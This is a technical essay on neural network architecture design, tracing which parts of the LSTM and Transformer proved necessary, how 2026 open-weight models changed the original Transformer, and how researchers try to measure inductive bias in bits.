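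Jozefowicz and colleagues also removed each gate in turn. Without the forget gate, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 89% to 29%, the same as a plain recurrent network's. It fell to 75% without the input gate and only to 87% without the output gate. The forget gate also seems to matter for language, though they describe it as relatively unimportant there because removing it made little difference in small models. They measured language performance by perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. In their larger models, removing the forget gate raised perplexity from 81 to 101, which is worse than the plain network's 98.

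### The forget gate's starting value

The most useful finding of the search was the benefit of starting b_f, the constant in the forget gate's equation, at 1. This constant is also called a bias, but not in the sense of inductive bias. Most people started it near zero, which starts the gate at about 0.5, so the backward signal halves at every step and the vanishing gradient returns. Starting the constant at 1 raises the gate to about 0.73, which leaves roughly 2,000 times as much of the signal after 20 steps.

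With this change, the LSTM's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 89.2% to 90.2%, slightly above the GRU's 89.6%. On XML it rose from 42.5% to 44.4%, which closed a little over half the gap to the GRU. Perplexity in the larger language models improved from 81.4 to 79.8. Some of the GRU's apparent superiority therefore came from a poor default setting in the LSTM. Gers and colleagues had already recommended a positive starting value in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners didn't know about it. Since the constant can change during training, its starting value is a mild built-in preference for remembering.

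### Versions that train in parallel

An LSTM computes its gates from its previous output, so step 500 has to wait for step 499. This wastes hardware that can do thousands of operations at once, and it is one of the main reasons why Transformers replaced LSTMs in language modelling. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, removed the dependence and computed the gates from the current input alone. Each step then has the form v_t = a_t v_{t−1} + b_t, where a_t and b_t are known in advance. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form:

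$$v_2=a_2(a_1v_0+b_1)+b_2=(a_2a_1)\,v_0+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through 4,096 steps in about a dozen rounds. Feng and colleagues also dropped the output gate, both uses of tanh and the separate cell state. Their minLSTM is a single line plus two gates:

$$h_t=f_t\odot h_{t-1}+i_t\odot(W_hx_t)$$

minLSTM has at most 38% of the LSTM's weights. A training step was 235 times faster than the LSTM's on sequences of 512 items and 1,361 times faster on 4,096, though the comparison used a plain implementation of the LSTM, not the heavily optimised one most people run. On a task that requires copying some symbols and ignoring others, one layer of minLSTM reached 38% accuracy, two layers 86% and three layers 96%. Feng and colleagues explain that the second layer's input already reflects the history read by the first,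 so stacking layers restores some of the dependence on history that the gates lost. On Shakespeare's works, minLSTM's loss was 1.555 and a Transformer's was 1.547. These small experiments, run on old graphics cards, provide little evidence about large language models.

Greff and colleagues found that the tanh on the cell's contents was critical, yet minLSTM works without it. They suspected that the tanh mattered because the cell can otherwise grow without limit, and that merging the input and forget gates would also prevent this. Feng and colleagues do something similar for tasks where the scale matters, by rescaling the two gates so that they add up to 1. The network therefore probably needs some limit on the size of its state, and tanh is one way to provide it.

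### The LSTM at the scale of language models

Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, a group that includes Hochreiter, kept more of the original and tried to fix its weaknesses. An LSTM struggles to replace a stored value when a better one comes along, and it stores only one number per cell. xLSTM has exponential gates, which can give a new item far more weight than everything stored so far, and it divides by the total weight to keep the result in range. One of its two cell types, the mLSTM, also replaces the single number with a matrix C:

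$$C_t=f_tC_{t-1}+i_t\,v_tk_t^{\top}$$

The mLSTM cell stores a list of numbers v in a matrix under a label k, and the network can later retrieve v by multiplying the matrix by a similar label. Like minLSTM, the mLSTM doesn't feed its output back into its gates, so it trains in parallel. The other cell type, the sLSTM, keeps this feedback.

Pöppel and colleagues turned a standard LSTM into an xLSTM step by step, training each version on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

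| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard LSTM with many layers | 2,417.86 |
| with residual connections | 35.46 |
| with a wider processing stage in each block | 26.01 |
| with exponential gates | 17.70 |
| with matrix memory in most blocks | 13.48 |

A Transformer of similar size reached 14.25. By far the largest gain came from residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, applying the same additive idea from layer to layer instead of from moment to moment. The deep stack of standard cells, with a perplexity of 2,418, had probably hardly trained, so the first row isn't a fair measure of the LSTM cell.

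The same study tested the gates in a version built only from mLSTM cells. Training broke down when the forget gate was fixed at exactly 1. With fixed values slightly below 1, which made the memory fade at a constant rate, perplexity was 13.95. Letting both gates depend on the input improved it to 13.43. Some forgetting was therefore necessary, but learning when to forget helped only modestly in this setting.

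In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTMs, all built from mLSTM cells, had a lower loss than Transformers modelled on Llama 2 at every compute budget, though the best xLSTM and the best Transformer of a given size performed about equally. Beck and colleagues suggest that the xLSTM had a lower loss at each budget because its memory needs less compute, which leaves more for a larger network. Hochreiter also co-wrote this study, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so an independent comparison with newer Transformers would be more convincing.

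### Which parts proved necessary

Of the LSTM's design choices, additive memory and forgetting seem the most likely to be necessary, at least for networks with a fixed-size memory. Both are still used in linear attention, a family of more efficient substitutes for the Transformer's attention that also store information in a matrix. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested models that mix such layers with ordinary attention, and found that designs without a suitable way to forget never matched a Transformer at recalling earlier details, whatever the mixture. Forgetting does not require a gate, however. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) lists two prominent approaches, the forget gate and the delta rule, which removes what the memory holds under a label before writing something new there.

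The value of the feedback from output to gates depends on the task. Pöppel and colleagues tested networks on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s. A network has to switch between "even" and "odd" each time it reads a 1, so what it writes must depend on what it already holds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the LSTM and the sLSTM scored 1.0, the mLSTM 0.04 and a Transformer 0.03. Yet xLSTMs with and without sLSTM cells did almost equally well on ordinary text, so average loss on text evidently doesn't reveal every ability an architecture lacks.

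Two 2026 designs are meant to recover this ability while keeping parallel training. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) arranges the gated updates in a tree instead of a chain, and the network can still count and track states. *SDG* (2026) divides the sequence into chunks and lets the memory's contents influence an extra gate only at chunk boundaries.

The peepholes, the connections between gates, the separate cell and hidden states, and the choice of tanh to limit the state look like historical accidents. The output gate is harder to judge, because it clearly helped small networks with speech and handwriting, but minLSTM works without it. Separate gates for erasing and writing seemed unnecessary in 2015, but *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a recent design, Gated DeltaNet-2, that has both and sets them separately for different parts of the memory. Perhaps having separate gates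 matters more when the memory is a large matrix than when it is a short list of numbers.

A fixed-size memory makes all these networks efficient on long sequences, but it also limits what they can recall. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026), a comparison on small artificial tasks, gating and rapid forgetting improved recall, but ordinary attention still did better because its memory grows with the sequence.

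## The design choices in the Transformer

An LSTM has a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every position in the text and can access any of them directly. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed it at Google for machine translation and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They gave reasons for most of their choices, but few concern language. The rest concern sequences in general, stable training, or the operations that graphics chips do fast, mainly multiplying large matrices.

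Text enters the network as tokens, and each token becomes a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The original model had one stack for processing the source sentence (the encoder) and another for generating the translation (the decoder). Most language models since have kept only the decoder.

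### Attention

For each token, the network multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the first one receives. For a whole sequence, the calculation is:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each row of Q, K and V belongs to one token, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, computed by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Softmax turns a token's scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

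Take the sentence "cats chase mice", with d = 4 and made-up numbers, and suppose the query of "chase" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | Score divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| chase | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| mice | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

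The output for "chase" is the weighted sum of the three values, 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10), or about (9.1, 3.3). Each of the other two tokens goes through the same calculation with its own query, and a GPU does all three at once.

The scores are divided by √d to help training. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of a query entry and a key entry then also has mean 0 and variance 1, and the sum of d such products has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so their scores would have a standard deviation of 8. If two scores differ by 8, softmax gives the lower one a weight of only 0.0003, and a small change in either score barely changes the weights. They suspected that this leaves gradient descent with very small gradients, much as the flat parts of the logistic curve do in a recurrent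 network. Dividing by 8 shrinks the difference to 1. The weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and softmax responds almost 600 times as strongly to a small change in its input.

Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product for speed. An older method, additive attention, compares queries and keys with a small neural network. It works better than unscaled dot products when d is large, but dot products are much faster in practice because chips and their software are highly optimised for matrix multiplication. When Vaswani and colleagues cut the keys from 64 entries to 16, their model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 25.8 to 25.1. They took this as a sign that a more sophisticated comparison than the dot product might help. But the smaller keys also left the model with about a tenth fewer weights, so this is weak evidence.

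Attention makes only weak assumptions about the data. Any token may matter to any other, and their contents determine how much. The softmax adds the odd assumption that each token's attention weights should sum to exactly 1, even if nothing in the text is relevant to that token. The Chinese company DeepSeek relaxes this assumption in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) by adding a learned number to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights can sum to less than 1, or even to nearly 0.

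### Word order

The calculation doesn't use a token's position. In "mice chase cats", every token has the same query, key and value as before, so the output for "chase" is again (9.1, 3.3), and the network can't distinguish who is chasing whom. Mijangos and colleagues describe this as permutation equivariance, meaning that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Attention by itself therefore treats a sentence as an unordered set, so designers have to add information about token order.

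Vaswani and colleagues did so by adding a second vector to each token's vector, made of sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)}=\sin\!\big(pos/10000^{2i/512}\big),\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)}=\cos\!\big(pos/10000^{2i/512}\big)$$

Here pos is the token's position and i picks out a pair of entries in the vector. The short waves distinguish neighbours and the long ones distinguish distant parts of the text. For any fixed distance, such as three tokens back, one linear function turns the vector for any position into the vector for the position at that distance. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would make it easy for the network to learn to attend by relative position. They also tried letting the network learn a vector for each position, and quality was nearly identical (25.7 BLEU, against 25.8 with the waves). They kept the waves because these might work on sequences longer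 than those in training. Order matters in music and computer code as well as in language, so this part encodes something about sequences in general.

### Heads, residual connections and the feed-forward layer

One round of attention gives each token a single weighted average. The model may need to use a verb's subject and object separately, but averaging mixes them together. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values of 64 entries. Eight heads of 64 take about as much computation as one head of 512. Translation quality fell from 25.8 to 24.9 BLEU with a single head, and to 25.4 with 32 very small heads.

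Some of the trained heads seemed to follow grammar. For example, two heads in the fifth layer were apparently involved in resolving what the word "its" referred to. No one had designed them to do this. The design only assumes that a token can relate to other tokens in several ways at once, which is true of many kinds of data.

The residual connections around each step are there to help training, because each step then only has to learn what to change. Their one restriction is that every step must produce vectors of the same length.

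The feed-forward step is a small network with one hidden layer:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward step expands the 512 numbers that represent each token to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. Like an LSTM, it applies the same weights at every position, and it is equivalent to a convolution with a window of one token. It has about 2.1 million weights in each layer, twice as many as the attention step in the encoder. Doubling its width to 4,096 raised translation quality to 26.2 BLEU. It consists almost entirely of two large matrix multiplications, so it runs very efficiently on the chips used for training and builds in hardly any assumptions about language.

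### The mask, the tokens and the objective

A network learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The decoder therefore has a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, giving it zero weight. In the example, "chase" could then attend only to "cats" and itself, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the output would be (8.8, 1.2).

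The mask comes from the task, since a system that writes from left to right never has the later words. The mask also makes training efficient, because one pass through a text of 1,000 tokens produces a prediction at every position. Mijangos and colleagues prove that masked attention assumes a total order, in which one of any two tokens comes first. As a side effect of the mask, a network with several masked layers can recover some information about order without position vectors, because after the first layer a token's vector depends on which tokens came before it.

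Tokenisation splits text into the units the network receives, and is probably the part of the design that assumes most about language. Vaswani and colleagues used byte-pair encoding for English and German. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, here about 37,000 tokens shared by both languages. The method assumes that frequent strings make good units. This is often true of stems and endings, but frequency is a poor guide to the structure of a number like 48,315. A program finds the units in data, but the vocabulary counts as built in because people choose the procedure and freeze it before training starts. The network also receives a common word as a single vector, so it has to learn the spelling indirectly.

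Next-token prediction as an objective looks like a strong assumption, but in principle it excludes nothing. The probability of any sequence is a product of such predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This holds for every distribution over sequences, including ones that look nothing like language. But the objective does contain preferences. It gives a comma as much weight as the answer to a question. DeepSeek also trains its V4 models to predict several tokens ahead, which favours internal states that are useful for predicting more than the next token. Vaswani and colleagues built in a preference for less certainty by training the network to put slightly less than all the probability on the correct token. This worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 but improved translations from 25.3 to 25.8 BLEU.

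### Where the normalisation goes

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector so that its numbers have mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\text{LN}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\text{mean}(z)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(z)+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

The learned vectors γ and β can then stretch and shift the result, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalisation is meant to stop the numbers from growing or shrinking as they pass through many layers. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each residual addition, but most current models normalise the input to each step instead.

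The choice of normalisation can strongly affect how soon a network generalises. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained a single-layer Transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. In this setup, networks usually memorise the training sums early and learn the general rule much later, a delay called grokking. Singh and colleagues varied normalisation because it affects learning without changing the model's capacity.

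In averages over five runs per setup, the network generalised soonest when only the input to the feed-forward step was normalised. Normalising the input to both the feed-forward and attention steps came second, and normalising only the input to attention came third, barely ahead of no normalisation. Within attention, normalising only the input to the values sped up generalisation a lot. Normalising only the input to the queries and keys was worse than no normalisation, and that network had still not generalised after 10,000 passes through the data.

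Their explanation is that the feed-forward step can memorise sums by using the overall size of its input vector as a shortcut. To check this, they took the network without normalisation, rescaled every input to that step to length 1, and measured the training loss. The loss was much higher while the network was memorising, and it fell as the network began to generalise. Normalising the input just before the step removes the information about size, so the network can't use the shortcut. By contrast, normalising the inputs to the queries and keys made attention concentrate on fewer tokens, which is a problem because the network needs to read both numbers to add them.

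The four main versions all arrived at the same kind of solution, which represents numbers as periodic waves. So the position of the normalisation changed how long the network took to find the rule, but not which rule it found. The order of speed was similar with three layers and with a simpler form of normalisation. This clearly shows that a choice made for stability also acts as an inductive bias. Singh and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to large language models. DeepSeek normalises the queries and keys in V4 to stop the scores from exploding, but it does this after applying the learned matrices, whereas Singh and colleagues did it before.

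### What has changed since 2017

Companies with closed models disclose little about their architectures. The newsletter writer boringbot points out in *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive* that none of them publishes anything comparable to DeepSeek's report. Current practice is therefore known mainly from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Part | Original Transformer | Leading open-weight models in 2026 | Main reason for the change |
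|---|---|---|---|
| Position | waves added to the input | rotated queries and keys, or nothing | relative distance, longer texts |
| Normalisation | layer normalisation | RMSNorm | speed and stability |
| Feed-forward function | negative numbers set to zero | gated functions such as SwiGLU | better results in practice |
| Keys and values | separate for every head | shared between heads, or compressed | memory |
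| Feed-forward weights | all used for every token | mixture of experts | compute |
| Attention layers | full attention everywhere | often mixed with cheaper kinds | longer texts |
| Residual path | plain addition | sometimes several streams, or attention over earlier layers | stability and quality |

Rotary position embeddings turn each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ, their dot product depends only on the distance between them:

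$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

With rotation, tokens 5 and 7 relate to each other exactly as tokens 105 and 107 do. Vaswani and colleagues had hoped their network would learn this from the sine and cosine waves, but rotation builds it in. In V4, DeepSeek rotates only the last 64 entries of each vector, so the others match on content alone.

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and does not subtract the mean. SwiGLU multiplies two versions of the input together, so that one controls how much of the other passes, much as an LSTM's gates do. Hardware also influences these choices. DeepSeek proposes replacing SwiGLU with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions, because those operations delay the matrix multiplications.

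Most of the other changes address how much computation the model needs, which has grown a lot since 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations for n tokens with vectors of length d, and a recurrent layer takes nd². For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of length 512, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence. Many models now accept a million tokens. At that length, with vectors of length 7,168, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the same formulas give about 140 times as many operations for attention as for recurrence.

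A model that generates text must also store the keys and values of every earlier token. Grouped-query attention shrinks this store by having several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek-V4 shrinks it much further by merging the entries of neighboring tokens. Some layers merge every few tokens' entries into one, and each query attends only to the highest-scoring merged entries. Other layers merge far larger blocks and attend to all the merged entries. With a million tokens, the store is about 2% of the size needed for a common form of grouped-query attention.

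DeepSeek also lets every query read the most recent tokens uncompressed, partly because a query can't otherwise see the other tokens in its own block, and partly because recent tokens "usually possess greater relevance to the query token in language modeling". The second reason is a hand-designed assumption about text, and it means that 2026 models have slightly stronger built-in assumptions about language than the original Transformer had.

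In a mixture of experts, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active for any one token. The design assumes that different tokens benefit from different weights, but its main purpose is to add weights without adding compute. The choice of experts doesn't have to be learned. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that the technique doesn't require full attention.

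The residual path has changed less often. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the single stream with several parallel ones, which a learned matrix mixes at each layer. Training was often unstable when this matrix was unrestricted, so DeepSeek forces its entries to be non-negative and its rows and columns to sum to 1. This prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal, much as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fixed the memory cell's connection to itself at 1.0. In Kimi K3, each layer instead uses attention to weight the outputs of earlier layers. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this adds about 4% to the cost of training and brings small but consistent improvements.

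### The return of recurrence

Hybrids, which combine different kinds of attention or memory, are the largest departure from the 2017 design. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 publicly documented model releases. None of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, but 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 were, as were 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to late September. Some of these hybrids only combine full attention with attention to nearby tokens. Others contain linear attention, the recurrent kind with a matrix memory.

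Kimi K3 is one of these. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention over compressed keys and values. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, reports that one full-attention layer in four is the most common proportion in this year's hybrids. The research firm SemiAnalysis traces K3's linear layers to a design that applies the LSTM's forget gate to the matrix. K3 has a separate gate value for each channel of the memory.

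Because these layers read tokens in order, Moonshot could drop explicit position information altogether. Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that has done so throughout. The developers of SGLang, software for running such models, explain that the recurrence provides position implicitly. One hand-designed source of order has therefore replaced another. Reading in sequence with gradual forgetting is arguably the stronger assumption, because it favours recent tokens as well as distinguishing tokens by position.

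Hardware also influenced how the network forgets. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that Moonshot put a lower limit of −5 on the logarithm of the decay so that the whole calculation could run on the chips' fast matrix units. A gate can therefore erase at most about 99.3% of what it controls in one step. This is probably harmless, but it restricts what the network can do for a reason unrelated to text.

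Developers don't all agree that hybrids are better. MiniMax, another Chinese company, moved from a hybrid with linear attention back to full attention, and then to a mixture of full and sparse attention. K2-Horizon, released in September 2026, uses full grouped-query attention in every layer. Published results rarely isolate the effect of each change. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announcement reports about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, but this figure combines the effects of the new architecture with those of better data and training recipes.

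### Did the Transformer win because it runs in parallel?

A common explanation of the Transformer's success is that, unlike the 1997 LSTM, it trains in parallel, and that its assumptions about text mattered little. Vaswani and colleagues gave parallel training as a main motive for dropping recurrence. Their smaller model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. On English-to-German translation, Google's earlier recurrent system scored 24.6 BLEU, and the larger Transformer scored 28.4 with the same estimated training compute. Vaswani and colleagues estimated compute from training time and GPU capacity, so the estimate would be too high for a network that left the GPUs partly idle. The comparison is therefore decent evidence about speed but poor evidence about how much each architecture learns per operation.

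Results from later recurrent networks strengthen the argument. Beck and colleagues' parallel xLSTMs had a lower loss than Transformers at equal compute. If the Transformer's assumptions had suited language much better than the LSTM's, speeding up the LSTM shouldn't have been enough to close the gap.

But parallel training can't be the whole explanation, because convolutional networks had it too. ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system from 2017, scored 25.16 BLEU, while the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the estimated compute. Vaswani and colleagues pointed to a difference that may account for this. In a recurrent network, information from a distant token passes through every step in between, and in a convolutional one it passes through several layers. In a Transformer it arrives in a single step, so the architecture's assumptions about sequences should make distant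 connections easier to learn.

Current models provide similar evidence. Developers have had recurrent layers that train in parallel for several years, and these layers need far less computation on long texts. Yet when Tan and colleagues examined 11 of the strongest open-weight models in September 2026, every one still had some way of looking up individual earlier tokens. Habit may explain part of this, since developers have spent years tuning their software for attention. Tan and colleagues also warn against inferring that any type of attention makes a model better. But the same developers have been willing to change almost everything else, and attention also recalled details better than a fixed-size memory in the comparisons on small artificial tasks.

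So the explanation seems right about language but wrong about assumptions in general. The Transformer contains very little that is specific to language, and versions of it also work well on images. Its ability to retrieve any earlier item exactly does seem to matter, for both text and other data, but it is less clear how much of this ability a model needs. Only about a quarter of the layers in Kimi K3 have it, and in November 2026 Moonshot replaced those layers in K3.1 Pro with layers that, Raschka notes, read at most 2,048 selected positions at a time.

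## Measuring how much bias an architecture contains

The Transformer seems to have few built-in assumptions about language, but it is hard to say how few without a unit. Researchers usually measure them in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Estimates for two versions of ResNet, a convolutional network for recognising images, range from 426 bits to more than 10⁴¹ bits, mainly because the methods measure different things.

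### The length of the design

The simplest method is to write down an architecture and its training procedure as briefly as possible and measure the length. In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a small Transformer in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. The file includes a tokeniser, code for calculating gradients, an optimiser, and the loops that train the model and generate text. Karpathy says it has the "full algorithmic content" of such a model and that everything else is for efficiency. Without indentation, the file has fewer than 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits. Source code usually compresses to about a third of its size, so the file would come to roughly 25,000 bits.

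*PicoGPT*, a JavaScript version by a programmer who goes by Kuberwastaken, is similar in size. The compressed program, including its training code, fits in a single QR code, which holds at most 2,953 bytes, or 23,624 bits.

The 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 take up far more space than PicoGPT's program. One compressed copy, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores the experts' weights at 2.5 bits each. At that size, all the weights would total 7 trillion bits, about 300 million times the size of the program. At 16 bits each, they would total about 1.9 billion times its size. K3 has a more elaborate design than PicoGPT, but even a description of it 100 times as long as PicoGPT's program would be less than a millionth of the size of the weights.

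This ratio is less informative than it looks. PicoGPT has only 4,064 weights, which at 16 bits each take less than three times as much space as the program. Changing a few numbers in the code would make the network vastly larger and increase the ratio, while hardly changing the design. Much of what the weights store is also arbitrary. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that repeating a training recipe from a new random start produces very different weights but about the same performance.

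The length of the program is more useful as an upper limit on how much its designers could have written in. Well-compressed English takes about one bit per character, so 24,000 bits could hold roughly 4,000 words. That is far too little for a grammar of English and a useful set of facts, even if the program contained nothing else. Karpathy's file trains a model on a list of names, and almost the only setting that obviously reflects them is the context length of 16 characters. The longest name has 15, according to a comment beside the setting.

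All these lengths depend on what the programming language already provides. Python supplies microgpt with logarithms and random numbers, and PicoGPT needs a browser to decompress and run it. The code in geohot's copy of *minGPT* takes about 300 lines even though it leaves the gradients to PyTorch, a library many times its own size. Carlini, in *chat gpt 2 in c*, needed about 3,000 bytes of C for a program that runs GPT-2 but can't train it. In theory, the choice of language matters only up to a constant:

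$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

Here K is the length of the shortest program in language U or V that produces x, and c is the length of an interpreter for V written in U. Because c is the same for every x, it is negligible for an object of 7 trillion bits, but it could easily be the larger part of the total for one of 24,000 bits.

Arora and Zhang deal with this by specifying what the reader knows. They imagine a referee who knows everything discovered by the time a test set was created and nothing discovered since, and they count the bits this referee would need to reproduce a result. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, they set the date at 2012. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal numbers, came later, so describing it to the referee takes about 100 bits. Convolution is older, so the referee already knows it as one of ten standard layer types.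 Naming it takes 4 bits, plus a few for settings such as the filter size.

On this count, the full recipe for ResNet-152 takes 729 bits if English is counted at one bit per character and 1,032 if it is counted at ten bits per word. The lower figure drops to 426 if the referee also knows AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Convolution, which most people would call the main assumption in ResNet, adds almost nothing to the count. This is reasonable for Arora and Zhang's purpose, which was to limit how far researchers could have fitted the design to the test images. But the 426 bits describe only what the design added to what the field already knew, and they leave out most of the bias in the network.

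### What selection adds

Testing N designs and keeping the best also adds information to an architecture, but at most log₂N bits if the list of designs is fixed beforehand. Ten thousand trials therefore add at most 13.3 bits, and doubling the number of trials raises that limit by one bit.

The limit is higher if earlier results influence later candidates. Suppose a team tests 1,000 variants of a design, keeps the best, tests 1,000 variants of that one, and continues for ten rounds. Each round supplies up to 10 bits, so the 10,000 trials can supply about 100 bits. If the team instead tests 10,000 small changes one at a time and keeps or drops each, the limit is 10,000 bits. Jozefowicz and colleagues' program kept modifying its best recurrent cells, so 13 bits is not a strict limit for its 10,000 designs either.

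Arora and Zhang describe the same difference in terms of error. If designers choose t models in advance and test them on n images, the largest gap between measured and true error grows at most like √(log t / n). If they can see each result before building the next model, the gap can grow like √(t / n). Arora and Zhang add that research teams borrow design ideas and even code from published work, so a new model can contain information from tests that its own designers never ran.

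People can contribute a lot of information to a design even when selection supplies only a few bits. Suppose a team tested a list of 10,000 candidates and found a design that takes 1,032 bits to describe, as ResNet-152 does by one count. The test supplied about 13 bits, and the people who wrote the list supplied the other 1,019 or so by knowing which designs to leave out. A program that proposed descriptions of that length at random would need about 2¹⁰³² attempts to find the same design. It would need far fewer to find one that worked equally well, since many designs might work. Measuring how much information a task requires therefore means estimating what fraction of possible designs would succeed.

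### The information a task demands

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, base their measure on this fraction, but apply it to the functions a learner could end up with instead of to designs. Among all the functions that fit the training data, they ask how many also do well on new data:

$$\tilde I=-\log_2 P\big(\text{test error}\le\varepsilon\;\big|\;\text{the function fits the training data}\big)$$

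In the oatmeal example, four rules still fit after six bowls, and only one predicts both remaining bowls correctly. The learner needs −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits from somewhere other than the data. If one mistake on the two bowls is acceptable, three of the four rules are good enough, and the learner needs only −log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.42 bits.

Nobody can count the functions for a real task, so Boopathy and colleagues approximate an upper limit from a simplified picture of the data. They assume that the images of each class are spread evenly over a sphere of their own, whose dimension m is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. They consider all functions on these spheres that don't change too abruptly, give them equal weight, and require a perfect fit to the training data. The result has this form:

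$$\tilde I\approx(2d^2E-nd)\,B$$

Here d is the number of classes and n is the number of training examples. E is the number of basic waves needed to build the functions, and B is the number of bits needed to specify each degree of freedom that the data don't determine. Halving the target error adds one bit to B. Each training example removes d degrees of freedom, while E grows roughly as Mᵐ, where M is the highest frequency allowed and m is the number of dimensions of variation. Adding one dimension therefore multiplies the requirement by about M.

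ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, so the data remove about 1.2 billion degrees of freedom, but the total requirement is about 10⁴¹ bits. Boopathy and colleagues infer that training data provide relatively little information compared with inductive bias. This follows from their starting point that almost any function is possible, in which case an example gives information only about inputs very similar to it.

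They also calculate how much bias each network supplies, by using its test error as the target:

| Network | CIFAR-10 (10³² bits) | ImageNet (10⁴¹ bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.250 | 2.063 |
| AlexNet | 2.709 | 2.290 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.195 | 2.362 |
| BiT-L, a large ResNet | 3.453 | 2.449 |
| ViT-H/14, a Transformer for images | 3.513 | 2.461 |

On ImageNet, a linear classifier, one of the simplest methods, has 84% as much bias as the best network. The Transformer scores higher than the convolutional networks, although it makes weaker assumptions about space. Boopathy and colleagues accept this because they measure how well a bias suits the task, not how strict it is. But the figures are test errors converted into bits, so they include the effect of anything else that reduced the error. Google had first trained both BiT-L and ViT-H/14 on about 300 million other images, and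 the measure cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the design. Boopathy and colleagues say their measure isn't meant to be quantitatively precise. It seems better suited to ranking tasks than to describing architectures.

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the upper limit with a direct estimate. The definition is nearly the same, but it names the distribution p from which the candidate functions h come:

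$$I=-\log_2 P_{h\sim p}\big(\text{test error of }h\le\varepsilon\big)$$

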